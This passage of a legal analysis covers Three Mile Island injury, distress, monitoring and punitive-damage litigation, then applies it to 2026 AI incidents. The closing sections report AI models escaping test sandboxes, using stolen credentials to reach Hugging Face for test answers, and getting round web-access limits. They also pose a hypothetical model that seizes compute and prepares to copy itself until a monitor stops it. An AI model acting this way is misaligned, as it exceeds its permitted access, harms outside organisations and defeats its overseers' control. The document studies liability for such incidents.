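Judge Sarokin dissented. He agreed that Pennsylvania law governed the suits from August 1988, but argued that compliance with a limitation period is judged on the day the plaintiff files. When these plaintiffs filed in 1985, Mississippi law applied and they had complied with it. He saw no sign that Congress had thought about deadlines at all. It had wanted to bring the Three Mile Island cases together so that they could continue, and extinguishing some of them conflicted with that purpose.

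Sarokin's reading seems better because it gives effect to the 1988 law without making timely claims late. But the plaintiffs did not argue for it on appeal. They accepted that the law imposed Pennsylvania's deadline and argued only that this was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1997.

These plaintiffs would probably have struggled to prove causation anyway. Those who sued in 1985, more than two years after a diagnosis, must have been diagnosed within about four years of the accident. That is early for a solid tumour caused by radiation, though not for leukaemia.

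### Twelve typical plaintiffs

After the other injury suits returned to federal court, the two sides agreed to put them under one case number "for administrative purposes". The suits were never a class action, and the agreement expressly left open whether the plaintiffs would share a trial.

In June 1993 Rambo adopted a plan that the plaintiffs' own lawyers had proposed. Each side would choose six "typical" plaintiffs. After the two sides had exchanged evidence, the twelve would go to trial on all their claims. One of the companies' choices then withdrew, so Rambo let the companies remove one of the plaintiffs' choices, which left ten.

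CBS News' *Court OKs Three Mile Island Suits* explains that a trial of test cases might predict the outcome of the remaining cases and lead to settlements. The choice of test plaintiffs matters a great deal for that purpose, since a jury's award to an unusually sympathetic person is a poor guide to what the others would receive. In this litigation the choice hardly mattered, because no jury heard the test cases and the ruling against the plaintiffs depended on expert evidence about how much radiation had escaped, which was equally important to everyone else's claims.

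### The reports that arrived late

Rambo first planned to choose a jury in July 1994. She issued close to a dozen scheduling orders, and the date slipped to June 1996. In November 1994 she told the parties to keep to a final timetable, which they had drafted themselves. The plaintiffs' reports on dose and medical causation were due on 1 March 1995.

The plaintiffs' lawyers filed reports from twelve experts on that day and three more batches during March without permission. In the autumn they tried to add reports from ten experts, most of whom they had not previously named. Rambo excluded these reports, explaining in January 1996 that she had to draw "a line in the sand". More reports arrived in February. She also complained that the lawyers were slipping in new reports as attachments to unrelated filings, which she considered bad faith.

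She was willing to consider late reports filed before her January 1996 warning if she had not already ruled on them, but she excluded those filed after it. Throwing out everything filed late would have ended much of the case and punished the plaintiffs for their lawyers' conduct. She had also reopened discovery for ten days in October 1995 so that the plaintiffs could examine original plant records, which they had been entitled to see for nearly a decade. She said she would probably have admitted the newer chromosome test if the results had been ready for the hearings that November.

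In August 1996 Rambo fined three of the lawyers, Arnold Levin, Laurence Berman and Lee Swartz, $500 each. The Third Circuit upheld the fines and the exclusions. It also refused the lawyers' request for a different judge and praised Rambo's patience. It noted that the test plaintiffs had barely identified the excluded evidence or explained how it would have changed the result.

The fines were trivial compared with the loss of evidence, which hurt the clients. Rambo's compromise limited the damage, but she admitted that she might have encouraged the late filing by tolerating it at first. If a court enforces its early deadlines, lawyers have a chance to improve before their clients have much to lose.

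### Judgment against everyone

In April 1996, the companies addressed their request for summary judgment to "All Plaintiffs", and Rambo agreed to treat it that way. Every plaintiff needed expert evidence of dose, but the experts had all filed their reports and none had provided adequate evidence. She reasoned that if the ten test plaintiffs could not get to a jury on this evidence, nobody else could, so it would be futile to let the other cases continue. The American Nuclear Society quotes her remark that the parties had had "nearly two decades to muster evidence".

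The other plaintiffs objected that they had never agreed to this. Members of a class action for damages can usually opt out, but nobody had offered these plaintiffs that choice. They wanted to use their own experts and theories. They had not promised to prove a dose of 10 rem, and they thought it unfair to penalize them for the test plaintiffs' missed deadlines.

In November 1999 the Third Circuit restored the other plaintiffs' claims, except those of a few whose lawyers had not filed briefs. It relied on a 1933 Supreme Court decision, *Johnson v. Manhattan Railway*. Under that decision, a judge can consolidate similar suits for convenience, but they remain separate, and a party to one does not become a party to the others.

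The Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution also guarantees a jury in many civil cases. Summary judgment is compatible with this right only if the person denied a jury trial has taken part in the proceeding or agreed to be bound by it. The court found no sign that the other plaintiffs had been able to oppose the companies' request for summary judgment. It compared the case with earlier litigation over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, in which it had refused to bind plaintiffs by the result of a thorough trial to which they were not parties.

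The court's suggestion that nobody had spoken for these plaintiffs was less convincing. The two firms that represented the test plaintiffs also represented more than 1,600 of the others, and somebody had raised the jury argument before Rambo, who dismissed it in a footnote. The other plaintiffs had, however, lacked a clear chance to present their own cases.

Rambo's other mistake was to require every plaintiff to prove a dose of at least 10 rem. The test plaintiffs had chosen that figure, but scientists assume that even the smallest dose carries some risk of cancer. The judges thought it made no sense that 10 rem could cause a tumour but 9.99 rem could not. The other plaintiffs were entitled to try to prove that a lower dose had made them ill.

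The companies appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that trial judges have always been able to dismiss meritless claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the companies had agreed the ten cases would not bind anyone else. In June 2000 the justices refused to hear the appeal, without giving reasons. They also turned down an appeal by the test plaintiffs, who argued that Rambo's long hearings on the experts had intruded on the jury's role, CBS News reported.

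### A victory on a closed record

The 1999 opinion restored the right to argue for a different radiation dose, but the judges noted that discovery was closed for all the plaintiffs. That remark turned out to matter more than the victory, because the plaintiffs had no more time to gather evidence of a different dose.

The case came back to the Third Circuit twice. On 30 April 2001 the court confirmed that discovery was over and that the remaining plaintiffs had to rely on whatever theories they had when it closed. But it again reversed the summary judgment against them, because it could not tell whether they had agreed to use only the test plaintiffs' theory. *In re TMI Cases Consolidated II* (Nygaard, 2002), the opinion that ended their claims, describes this ruling.

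Rambo examined the record and found that the remaining plaintiffs' theory had the same defects as the test plaintiffs' theory, so she granted summary judgment again. The plaintiffs complained that this effectively penalized them for missing deadlines, but the Third Circuit affirmed on 3 December 2002. Nygaard wrote that they were "stuck with the record". His opinion was only a few paragraphs long, while earlier opinions had run to hundreds of pages. The court marked it as not precedential, so it does not bind later panels.

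Swartz, one of the lawyers Rambo had fined, said nothing more could be done and he doubted the Supreme Court would take the case. Associated Press' *For Three Mile Island plaintiffs, legal action is over, lawyers say* also describes Terry and Joanne Koller, who sued in 1986. Their daughter was born with deformed feet less than five months after the accident. By 2002 the daughter had finished college, and her father said they had known the case was "dead in the water".

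One business claim was still open after the injury cases ended. According to TMI Alert, seventeen firms in Lancaster County, including the amusement park Dutch Wonderland, were seeking lost revenue.

### One theory for two thousand people

The remaining plaintiffs won twice on appeal but still lost on a theory that lawyers had developed for ten test plaintiffs. After discovery closed in 1995, the outcome of every case depended on that theory, although no court had held that the ten could bind the others.

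One reason for allowing this is the time that separate hearings would have taken. Rambo's hearings on the experts took almost five weeks. If she had heard the other 1,990 plaintiffs in groups of ten, with new experts for each group, the hearings would have taken about nineteen more years. The groups would all have argued about the same release from the same plant, so different results would have been hard to justify. A company that has won on a shared question could also fairly object to defending itself on that question another 199 times.

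The plaintiffs had neither the protections of a class action nor the benefits of separate suits. In 1980 Rambo had refused to certify a general class for injury claims. Certifying one would have required her to check that the named plaintiffs adequately represented everyone else. Nobody made that check for the ten test plaintiffs, and their 10 rem theory did not suit everyone. A child with leukaemia would reach a 50 per cent probability of causation at about 3 rem, on the Chernobyl estimate for childhood leukaemia. A lawyer acting only for that child would have had good reason to try to prove a dose of 3 rem instead of 10.

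It probably would not have saved the claim. The NRC staff's upper bound from radiation measurements was about 1.4 rem, which gives a probability of roughly 31 per cent on the same estimate. Most adults would have needed far more than 10 rem, so a lower figure did not help them. The unfairness was real, but it is hard to identify a plaintiff who would have won without it.

The efficient approach would have been easier to defend if Rambo had made its consequences clear in 1993. She could have announced that evidence about the release would apply to everyone, and given each plaintiff's lawyer a deadline for proposing a different dose or expert. Instead, the plaintiffs had an agreement preserving their separate rights and a plan to try ten people's claims. They could take part only after the deadline for new evidence had passed.

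## Claims for fear, future risk and punishment

Most people near the plant never developed a tumour, but they lived through a frightening week, and some worried for years about falling ill. Claims for distress or future risk do not require proof that radiation has already made somebody ill, and punitive damages depend mainly on how badly the defendant behaved. All three therefore look better suited to a near-catastrophe than claims over tumours do.

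### Distress after the accident

The Kemeny Commission found the most distress among people living within five miles of the plant and in families with preschool children. Later researchers found effects that lasted longer than the commission had thought. Evelyn Bromet, a psychiatric epidemiologist, found more anxiety and depression in the year after the accident among mothers of young children near Three Mile Island than among similar mothers near another Pennsylvania nuclear plant. The psychologist Andrew Baum and colleagues found that residents tested about seventeen months after the accident had more symptoms of stress than people living elsewhere, did worse on tasks requiring concentration and had higher levels of stress hormones in their urine, though the stress was mostly mild.

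A distress claim avoids the problem of dose, because people can be terrified without receiving any radiation. But courts have long restricted such claims, fearing they would be easy to fake and too numerous to handle. Until 1970, Pennsylvania generally allowed damages for fright only if the defendant's carelessness had also caused a physical impact. The state's Supreme Court dropped that rule in *Niederman v. Brodsky*. A car had skidded onto the pavement, missed a man and hit his son, and the man developed serious heart trouble. The court let him sue because the car had put him in danger and he had feared it would hit him.

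*Niederman* allows damages for only a narrow kind of near miss. Pennsylvania courts usually still required bodily symptoms, and the plaintiff had to have been in danger of a physical impact. A resident whose ulcer flared up might have met the first requirement. The second is harder to apply to someone five miles from a reactor that might have released a radioactive cloud, and no jury ever considered the question.

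Pennsylvania eventually ruled out damages for fear of developing cancer for people who do not have it. In *Simmons v. Pacor* (1996), the state's Supreme Court considered workers exposed to asbestos who had thickened lung linings but no symptoms. It held that damages for their fear and their increased risk of cancer were too speculative, as Newman (1997) recounts in the court's opinion in *Redland Soccer v. Department of Army*. A resident near Three Mile Island with no physical change would have had an even weaker claim.

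### The fear of another accident

Residents also tried to use their distress to stop the plant's undamaged reactor, TMI-1, from restarting. It was shut down for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC ordered Metropolitan Edison to keep it shut until the agency could decide whether it was safe.

People Against Nuclear Energy, a group of Harrisburg-area residents, told the NRC that a restart would cause severe psychological harm. It described anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers, and predicted that fear would drive away the doctors, teachers and businesses that the towns needed. The group relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. The NRC refused to take evidence on these harms. In 1982 a federal appeals court sided with the residents in *People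 Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, holding that the statute covered psychological health.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice Rehnquist accepted that health includes psychological health, but wrote that the statute covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. The NRC had studied the low-level radiation, fog and river warming that the restart would cause, as well as the possible effects of an accident. But Rehnquist reasoned that the residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, which was not a physical change because "a risk is, by definition, unrealized in the physical world."

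Rehnquist also doubted that an agency could in practice distinguish people made ill by the risk from people made ill by their opposition to a government decision. He compared the case to earlier suits by neighbours who feared crime from a planned jail. Neither the severity of the harm nor the recent accident made a difference, because the statute concerns the future effects of government decisions and provides no remedy for past ones.

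Rehnquist's opinion did not rule on damages. He compared his test to the rule in negligence law that a harm must be closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct, but added in a footnote that a connection too weak for one purpose might be strong enough for the other. Dougherty (1983) thought the result hard to fault but complained that the opinion left questions unresolved. Genuine distress is also easier to identify in a damages suit, because a court can examine one plaintiff's symptoms and medical history, while an agency would have to assess a whole region.

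### Paying for medical checks

*Medical Monitoring* (Garner, Kornman and Coats, 2000) separates claims for monitoring from claims for fear or for an increased risk of disease. If a release gives somebody a 5 per cent chance of a cancer that would cause $1 million in losses, a claim for increased risk would seek $50,000 now, even though the cancer will probably never develop. A claim for medical monitoring would seek only the cost of regular tests to catch the cancer early.

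In 1980 Judge Rambo allowed a Three Mile Island class action for medical monitoring, before Pennsylvania's courts had decided whether people could sue for it. One county court rejected such a claim in 1982 because the plaintiff had no actual injury. Another accepted one in 1985, reasoning that people who could not afford tests might discover a fatal illness too late. The Three Mile Island claim never went to trial. The class's 1981 settlement included the $5 million health fund, which did not pay for individuals' check-ups.

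The law developed mainly through a case about a railway yard at Paoli, outside Philadelphia, where workers had used polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial chemicals, for more than 25 years (Becker, 1994, *In re Paoli RR Yard PCB Litigation*). In an earlier appeal, in 1990, the Third Circuit had predicted that Pennsylvania would allow people living nearby to claim for medical monitoring. The court reasoned that a jury could decide whether somebody needed tests without guessing whether that person would fall ill. It also hoped the cost would discourage companies from releasing toxic chemicals.

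In 1994 the court added that plaintiffs could recover monitoring costs only if a reasonable doctor would recommend different tests from those they would have needed anyway. Otherwise, a polluter would be paying for ordinary health care. Some of the Paoli residents eventually took their claims to a jury and lost. The Third Circuit upheld the judge's instructions on monitoring costs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Paoli R.R. Yard PCB Litig*.

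Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted most of this approach in *Redland*. The plaintiffs included children who had played football on a former Army landfill about five miles south of Harrisburg. As Newman explained, the state already allowed monitoring claims over asbestos, and there was no good reason to limit them to that substance. A plaintiff in Pennsylvania must now prove all of these things:

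- exposure above normal background levels
- exposure to a substance known to be hazardous
- negligence by the defendant that caused the exposure
- a significantly increased risk of a serious disease that takes time to appear
- a test that can detect the disease early
- a programme of tests different from what doctors would normally recommend
- a reasonable medical need for that programme

A claim can fail solely because the plaintiff cannot prove negligence. In the Environmental Law Reporter's *O'Neal v. Department of the Army* (1994), landowners with contaminated wells failed to prove that the Army had been negligent and recovered neither monitoring costs nor damages for distress. Plaintiffs at Three Mile Island would have had less trouble with this requirement because the companies had admitted exceeding a federal release limit.

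Plaintiffs seeking medical monitoring would again have had difficulty proving a large enough dose. At about the official maximum dose, an adult's existing cancer risk would have risen by 0.2 per cent at most, which would give a doctor no reason to order extra tests. At 10 rem, the increase could be as much as 20 per cent, and a monitoring claim would be plausible. Monitoring would therefore have helped people who could prove a moderate dose but could not show that radiation was the probable cause of a cancer, but the Three Mile Island plaintiffs had no usable evidence of such doses.

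### The limits in federal law

The U.S. Supreme Court was much less receptive to such claims in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter, had worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. He had no symptoms but feared cancer, so he sued under the federal law that covers injured railway workers, seeking money for his distress and for future check-ups.

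The Court rejected both claims. It held that contact with a substance that might cause disease years later was not the kind of physical impact that supports a distress claim. On monitoring, it noted that tens of millions of people might have had exposures that could justify some tests. Paying for all of them could create unlimited liability and use up money needed by people who were already ill. The Court rejected ordinary lump-sum damages for monitoring but did not rule out a more limited remedy, such as a court-supervised fund. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, would have allowed the monitoring claim.

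*Buckley* does not change Pennsylvania law, and public liability actions over nuclear accidents are normally decided under state law. But in 2002, in litigation over the Hanford nuclear weapons site in Washington State, the Ninth Circuit held that the Price-Anderson Act does not allow people without a physical injury to claim for medical monitoring or emotional distress, because the Act's definition of a nuclear incident requires injury or damage. A defendant in Pennsylvania could make the same argument, so *Redland* does not guarantee medical monitoring after a reactor accident.

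A federal court can also hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 class members to other businesses, but not about the remaining 6,332. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the second group could not sue for damages over the risk that somebody might have seen the false information.

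Justice Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she cannot claim damages for the crash that did not happen. A court may still order a defendant to stop creating a serious and imminent danger. This reasoning applies directly to an averted disaster, because the danger has passed by the time anyone sues.

Kavanaugh left open whether distress caused by knowing about a risk would be enough for standing. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), the Third Circuit let a woman sue for damages after hackers stole and published her personal data. It held that a substantial risk of identity theft can support standing if it has already caused other concrete harm, such as distress or spending on protection. An evacuee with a motel bill or serious anxiety would therefore probably have standing in Pennsylvania's federal courts, but to win damages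 they would still have to satisfy the state's rules on distress or economic loss.

### Why punishment seemed to fit

In Pennsylvania, a jury can award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, which includes reckless indifference to other people's rights but not ordinary carelessness. The amount depends largely on what the defendant did, so a company that recklessly endangered thousands of people could owe large punitive damages even if it caused little harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. Compensation would be $10, but a jury could reasonably add thousands of dollars as punishment.

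Karen Silkwood's case seemed to show that this could work in the nuclear industry. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), she was a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel. Over three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her body and then in her apartment, and the company had to destroy many of her belongings. She died in an unrelated car accident the following week. Her father sued, and the company argued that she had taken the plutonium home to embarrass it. The jury rejected that explanation, although nobody established exactly how the plutonium left the plant.

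On 18 May 1979, seven weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the jury in the Kerr-McGee case awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. There was evidence that Kerr-McGee had followed most federal rules, but an NRC official testified that it had not kept radiation as low as reasonably achievable. The trial judge held that staying within numerical limits did not protect the company from punishment for gross recklessness. An appeals court threw out the punitive award because it thought only the federal government could punish unsafe nuclear operators. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4. Justice White reasoned that Congress had left state-law remedies in place and that a company could pay both a federal fine and punitive damages.

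According to McKay (1985), Silkwood's personal injury claim in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corporation* was mainly for fear and anxiety. She had no cancer, and an autopsy found plutonium equal to 25 to 50 per cent of the lifetime amount then permitted for plutonium workers. Unlike the people around Three Mile Island, she had measurements proving her exposure.

McKay's opinion also shows how much punitive damages still depend on actual harm. His court had already held that workers' compensation law barred the $500,000 for personal injury, which left only $5,000 for ruined belongings and a punitive award 2,000 times as large. Oklahoma set no fixed ratio between the two and let jurors consider the danger the company had created, but McKay wrote that the award must be "disciplined by reference to injuries actually caused by the defendant". Because the jury might have counted Silkwood's personal injury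 when it set the award, he ordered a new trial on punitive damages. Judge Doyle called it "atrocious" to repeat an eleven-week trial. The parties settled in August 1986 for $1.38 million (Stars and Stripes, 1986), about 13 per cent of the original verdict.

Later Supreme Court decisions make it even harder to win punitive damages for a near-catastrophe. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the justices said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, though they allowed exceptions for very bad conduct that causes a small economic loss. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), they held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, so one resident cannot collect punitive damages on behalf of a whole city. Jurors can still consider the danger to others when judging how bad the conduct was, and they can consider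 what might have happened to the plaintiff.

### Which money could pay

The Three Mile Island plaintiffs sought punitive damages only from GPU and Metropolitan Edison. They alleged that the companies had recklessly ignored information about faulty equipment, knowingly broken the plant's operating rules and falsified leak tests. Metropolitan Edison's 1984 plea of no contest to operating the plant in violation of NRC regulations gave these allegations some support.

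The companies replied that the Price-Anderson Act existed to compensate victims and so did not allow punitive damages. In 1985 Rambo wrote that she might have agreed if the Supreme Court had not just decided *Silkwood*. That case did not involve the Act's insurance scheme, but the justices had discussed the Act and found that Congress expected ordinary state remedies to remain. She let the claims continue on the condition that no punitive damages came from the $85 million federal layer, because taxpayers could not pay them.

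She also answered the concern that punitive damages would use up the victims' fund. Courts could decide who was paid first, and she presumed that actual losses would come before punitive awards. Punitive damages would not increase the companies' maximum liability either, because they would count towards the same $560 million ceiling.

That ruling lapsed in 1986, when the Third Circuit decided that the cases belonged in state court. After Congress returned them to federal court, Rambo (1994) reached the same result in *Rogers v. Metropolitan Edison Co*. The companies appealed again and lost in October 1995. Judge McKee's opinion, which the Environmental Law Reporter published in full, relied on the Act's coverage of "any legal liability" from a nuclear incident. Congress had restricted punitive damages in 1988, but only for later accidents and only where the federal government would have to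 pay on the defendant's behalf. A House committee had considered barring any use of the scheme's money for punitive damages, but dropped the idea because companies might have faced unlimited liability outside the scheme.

*TMI Plaintiffs Can Seek Damages* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1995) noted that both the commercial insurance and the reactor owners' contributions, which together came to $475 million in 1979, could therefore pay damages. McKee said the trial judge could put compensation first and limit or even refuse punitive awards if money was short.

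This arrangement would have punished the wrong people. Insurers would have paid first, then reactor owners across the country, most of whom had nothing to do with the accident. The companies raised this problem, citing a Pennsylvania rule that wrongdoers cannot pass punitive damages for their own conduct to an insurer. McKee replied that the scheme would spread the cost across the industry without penalising one plant more than another. That reply shows the scheme could pay an award, but it weakens the case for making one, since the award was meant to punish GPU and Metropolitan Edison in particular.

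The 1988 restriction on punitive damages still protects contractors whom the Department of Energy indemnifies. It would not normally protect owners of large commercial reactors, because the federal government no longer indemnifies them. Punitive damages after a reactor accident therefore remain possible if state law allows them.

### Why nobody received any

In December 1982 Rambo had postponed the punitive claims until after the claims for compensation. That avoided delay, but a plaintiff who lost on compensation could then not seek punitive damages. Pennsylvania law led to the same result, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Kirkbride v. Lisbon Contractors* (1989) that punitive damages are available only as part of a successful claim, although they need not be proportionate to the compensation. Rambo granted summary judgment against all the injury plaintiffs eight months after McKee's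 ruling. The punitive claims ended when the last of those plaintiffs lost in 2002.

The evacuees and businesses in the 1981 settlement were best able to prove that the accident had caused them losses. They had also sought punitive damages, but they gave up their claims in exchange for compensation. The plaintiffs still seeking punitive damages in 1995 had tumours but could not prove what had caused them. As a result, no civil jury ever decided whether the companies had been reckless.

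### Whether exposure to risk is itself a harm

If the law treated exposure to danger as a harm, everyone near the plant might have had a claim for compensation, and the punitive claim would have had a compensable harm to support it. There is a reasonable case for treating exposure this way. If somebody plays Russian roulette with a sleeping man and the chamber is empty, the man has been treated terribly even if he never finds out. He would have paid to avoid the danger, and having to compensate him would give people a good reason not to create it.

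But this example shows more clearly that he was wronged than that he was harmed, because he wakes up exactly as he would have done otherwise. The criminal law can punish reckless endangerment without deciding that he suffered a loss, whereas compensation is supposed to make up for one. A lingering risk can itself cause losses. Someone who has received a large dose of radiation may need tests, pay more for life insurance or change their plans, even if they never develop cancer. The danger that the core would melt through its vessel was over within days and left nothing comparable behind.

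Someone paid $50,000 for a 5 per cent chance of a $1 million loss from cancer would be badly undercompensated if they developed it. Allowing a second claim for the full loss would make the company pay too much overall. Pennsylvania avoids this by making people wait until they fall ill and setting a separate deadline for suing over a later disease. That is fairer to those who become ill if they can prove the cause, but at low doses of radiation they usually cannot.

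Courts also worry about unlimited claims, but liability for the radiation that actually escaped would have been limited. The projected cancer deaths had an expected cost of $7 million, or $3.50 for each of about two million people. Distributing such small sums could easily cost more than they are worth.

Proof is the bigger obstacle to claims for the catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose it would have killed 10,000 people, a loss of $100 billion at $10 million per life. Each of the two million residents would be owed $500 if its probability was 1 in 100, but only $5 if it was 1 in 10,000. The Kemeny Commission gave no probability that a court could use, so a jury would have had to choose between $5 and $500 with even less evidence than the test plaintiffs had for their radiation doses.

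## What could be claimed after a contained AI near-disaster

In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. According to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The models escaped, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials to enter its systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

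This comes close to a contained AI near-disaster, an AI incident with catastrophic potential that people stop after it has caused little or no outside harm. How much potential it had is debatable. Models that can do this to a technology company could presumably do it to a hospital or a power company, but these models seem to have acted only to get the test answers.

### The incidents and lawsuits of 2026

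OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that provided the tests, had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

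Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The department could claim little more than wasted staff time.

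Two lawsuits followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), his complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

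OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit meritless. It says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A group of state attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month.

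No court had decided either suit by then, and none of the organisations the models entered is known to have sued or received compensation, so the likely results can only be worked out from hypothetical cases. The three below assume California law applies, since both companies are headquartered there.

### An agent damages one outside company

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking ability. The agent leaves the test environment, enters a freight company's network, deletes files and copies customer records. The company's staff cut it off after two days. Investigators then discover that it had also gained enough access to close several ports, though the ports never stopped working.

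| Who lost what | Amount | Likely result in a negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company: investigating and rebuilding its systems | $600,000 | Strong claim |
| Freight company: trade lost while the systems were down | $400,000 | Good claim if the court accepts that the agent damaged the company's property |
| The freight company's customers: late deliveries | $3 million | Weak claim, because this is pure economic loss |
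| Everyone who depends on the ports | Nothing, though a closure would have cost $2 billion | No claim |

The freight company's claim depends partly on whether deleted files count as damaged property, which courts have disagreed about. A company whose data the agent only copied would find it harder to show damage. Section 502 of California's Penal Code avoids this problem by letting a computer's owner sue anyone who knowingly accessed it without permission and recover the cost of checking what the intruder changed.

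LASST relies on this section, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The word "knowingly" makes this difficult, because a developer that did not know its agent had left the test can deny that it knowingly entered anything. LASST answers that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to the summary of the complaint in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

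LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The plaintiff still has to prove the other parts of the claim. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). LASST also has a problem that the freight company would not have, because the agents hacked Hugging Face and a nonprofit may have to show some loss of its own.

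But the freight company might have trouble deciding whom to sue. Anthropic and Irregular both missed the open internet connection in their tests. In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. A victim could sue the developer or the tester, and each could blame the other. A government tester might also claim immunity, as the NRC did when GPU sued it.

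Causation should be fairly easy to prove, because the freight company's records of what happened on its own network should match the developer's records of what the agent did.

If the freight company wins, it recovers about $1 million. It could also seek punitive damages if the developer consciously ignored the danger, but the Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times the compensation would cap them at about $9 million. The developer would then owe at most about $10 million for an incident that nearly cost the country $2 billion.

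### Breach without a numerical limit

At Three Mile Island, the companies breached their duty once the radioactive material crossing the site boundary exceeded the regulatory limit. No regulator has set a comparable limit for AI agents, so a court would have to ask what a reasonable developer would have done.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because an American court deciding what was reasonable can look at common industry practice and at guidance such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. The court does not have to accept common practice as good enough. In a 1932 opinion, also written by Learned Hand, a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little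 compared with the cargo it could have saved. OpenAI's point that every major laboratory has the same problem would therefore not be a complete defence.

A plaintiff could learn a lot about the available precautions from the developers' own reports. In July, Anthropic named several that could have prevented its three incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests began and watching the records in real time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that Anthropic built later, which blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them. But a plaintiff can use one to show that a precaution was possible if the defendant denies it.

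Anthropic's figures allow a rough Hand formula calculation. Six of 141,006 test runs led to intrusions at three organisations. If each organisation lost $1 million, the harm averaged about $21 per run. Checking the connections once for a large batch of tests would surely cost less than $21 per run, so skipping the check looks careless even if a court ignores any worse harm that might have happened.

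Whether a court counts the averted catastrophe matters much more when the precaution is expensive. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved staff to security work until they had met certain criteria. Suppose a pause costs a developer $100 million. Preventing $3 million of ordinary harm would not justify the pause, but preventing a $100 billion catastrophe would if the pause lowered the chance of one by at least about 1 in 1,000. A plaintiff who argues that an AI developer should have stopped training would force a court to decide whether the averted catastrophe counts, which the Three Mile Island courts never had to do.

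Plaintiffs will also argue that the danger was obvious. California alleges in its complaint that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored clear signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI disputes the state's account, but any developer that carelessly runs a similar test in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that nobody could have expected an escape.

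### The danger never leaves the laboratory

Suppose a model takes control of much of its developer's computing equipment and prepares to copy itself to servers around the world. A monitor stops it minutes before the copying would begin. The developer spends $40 million on an investigation and a pause in training, and nobody outside the laboratory notices.

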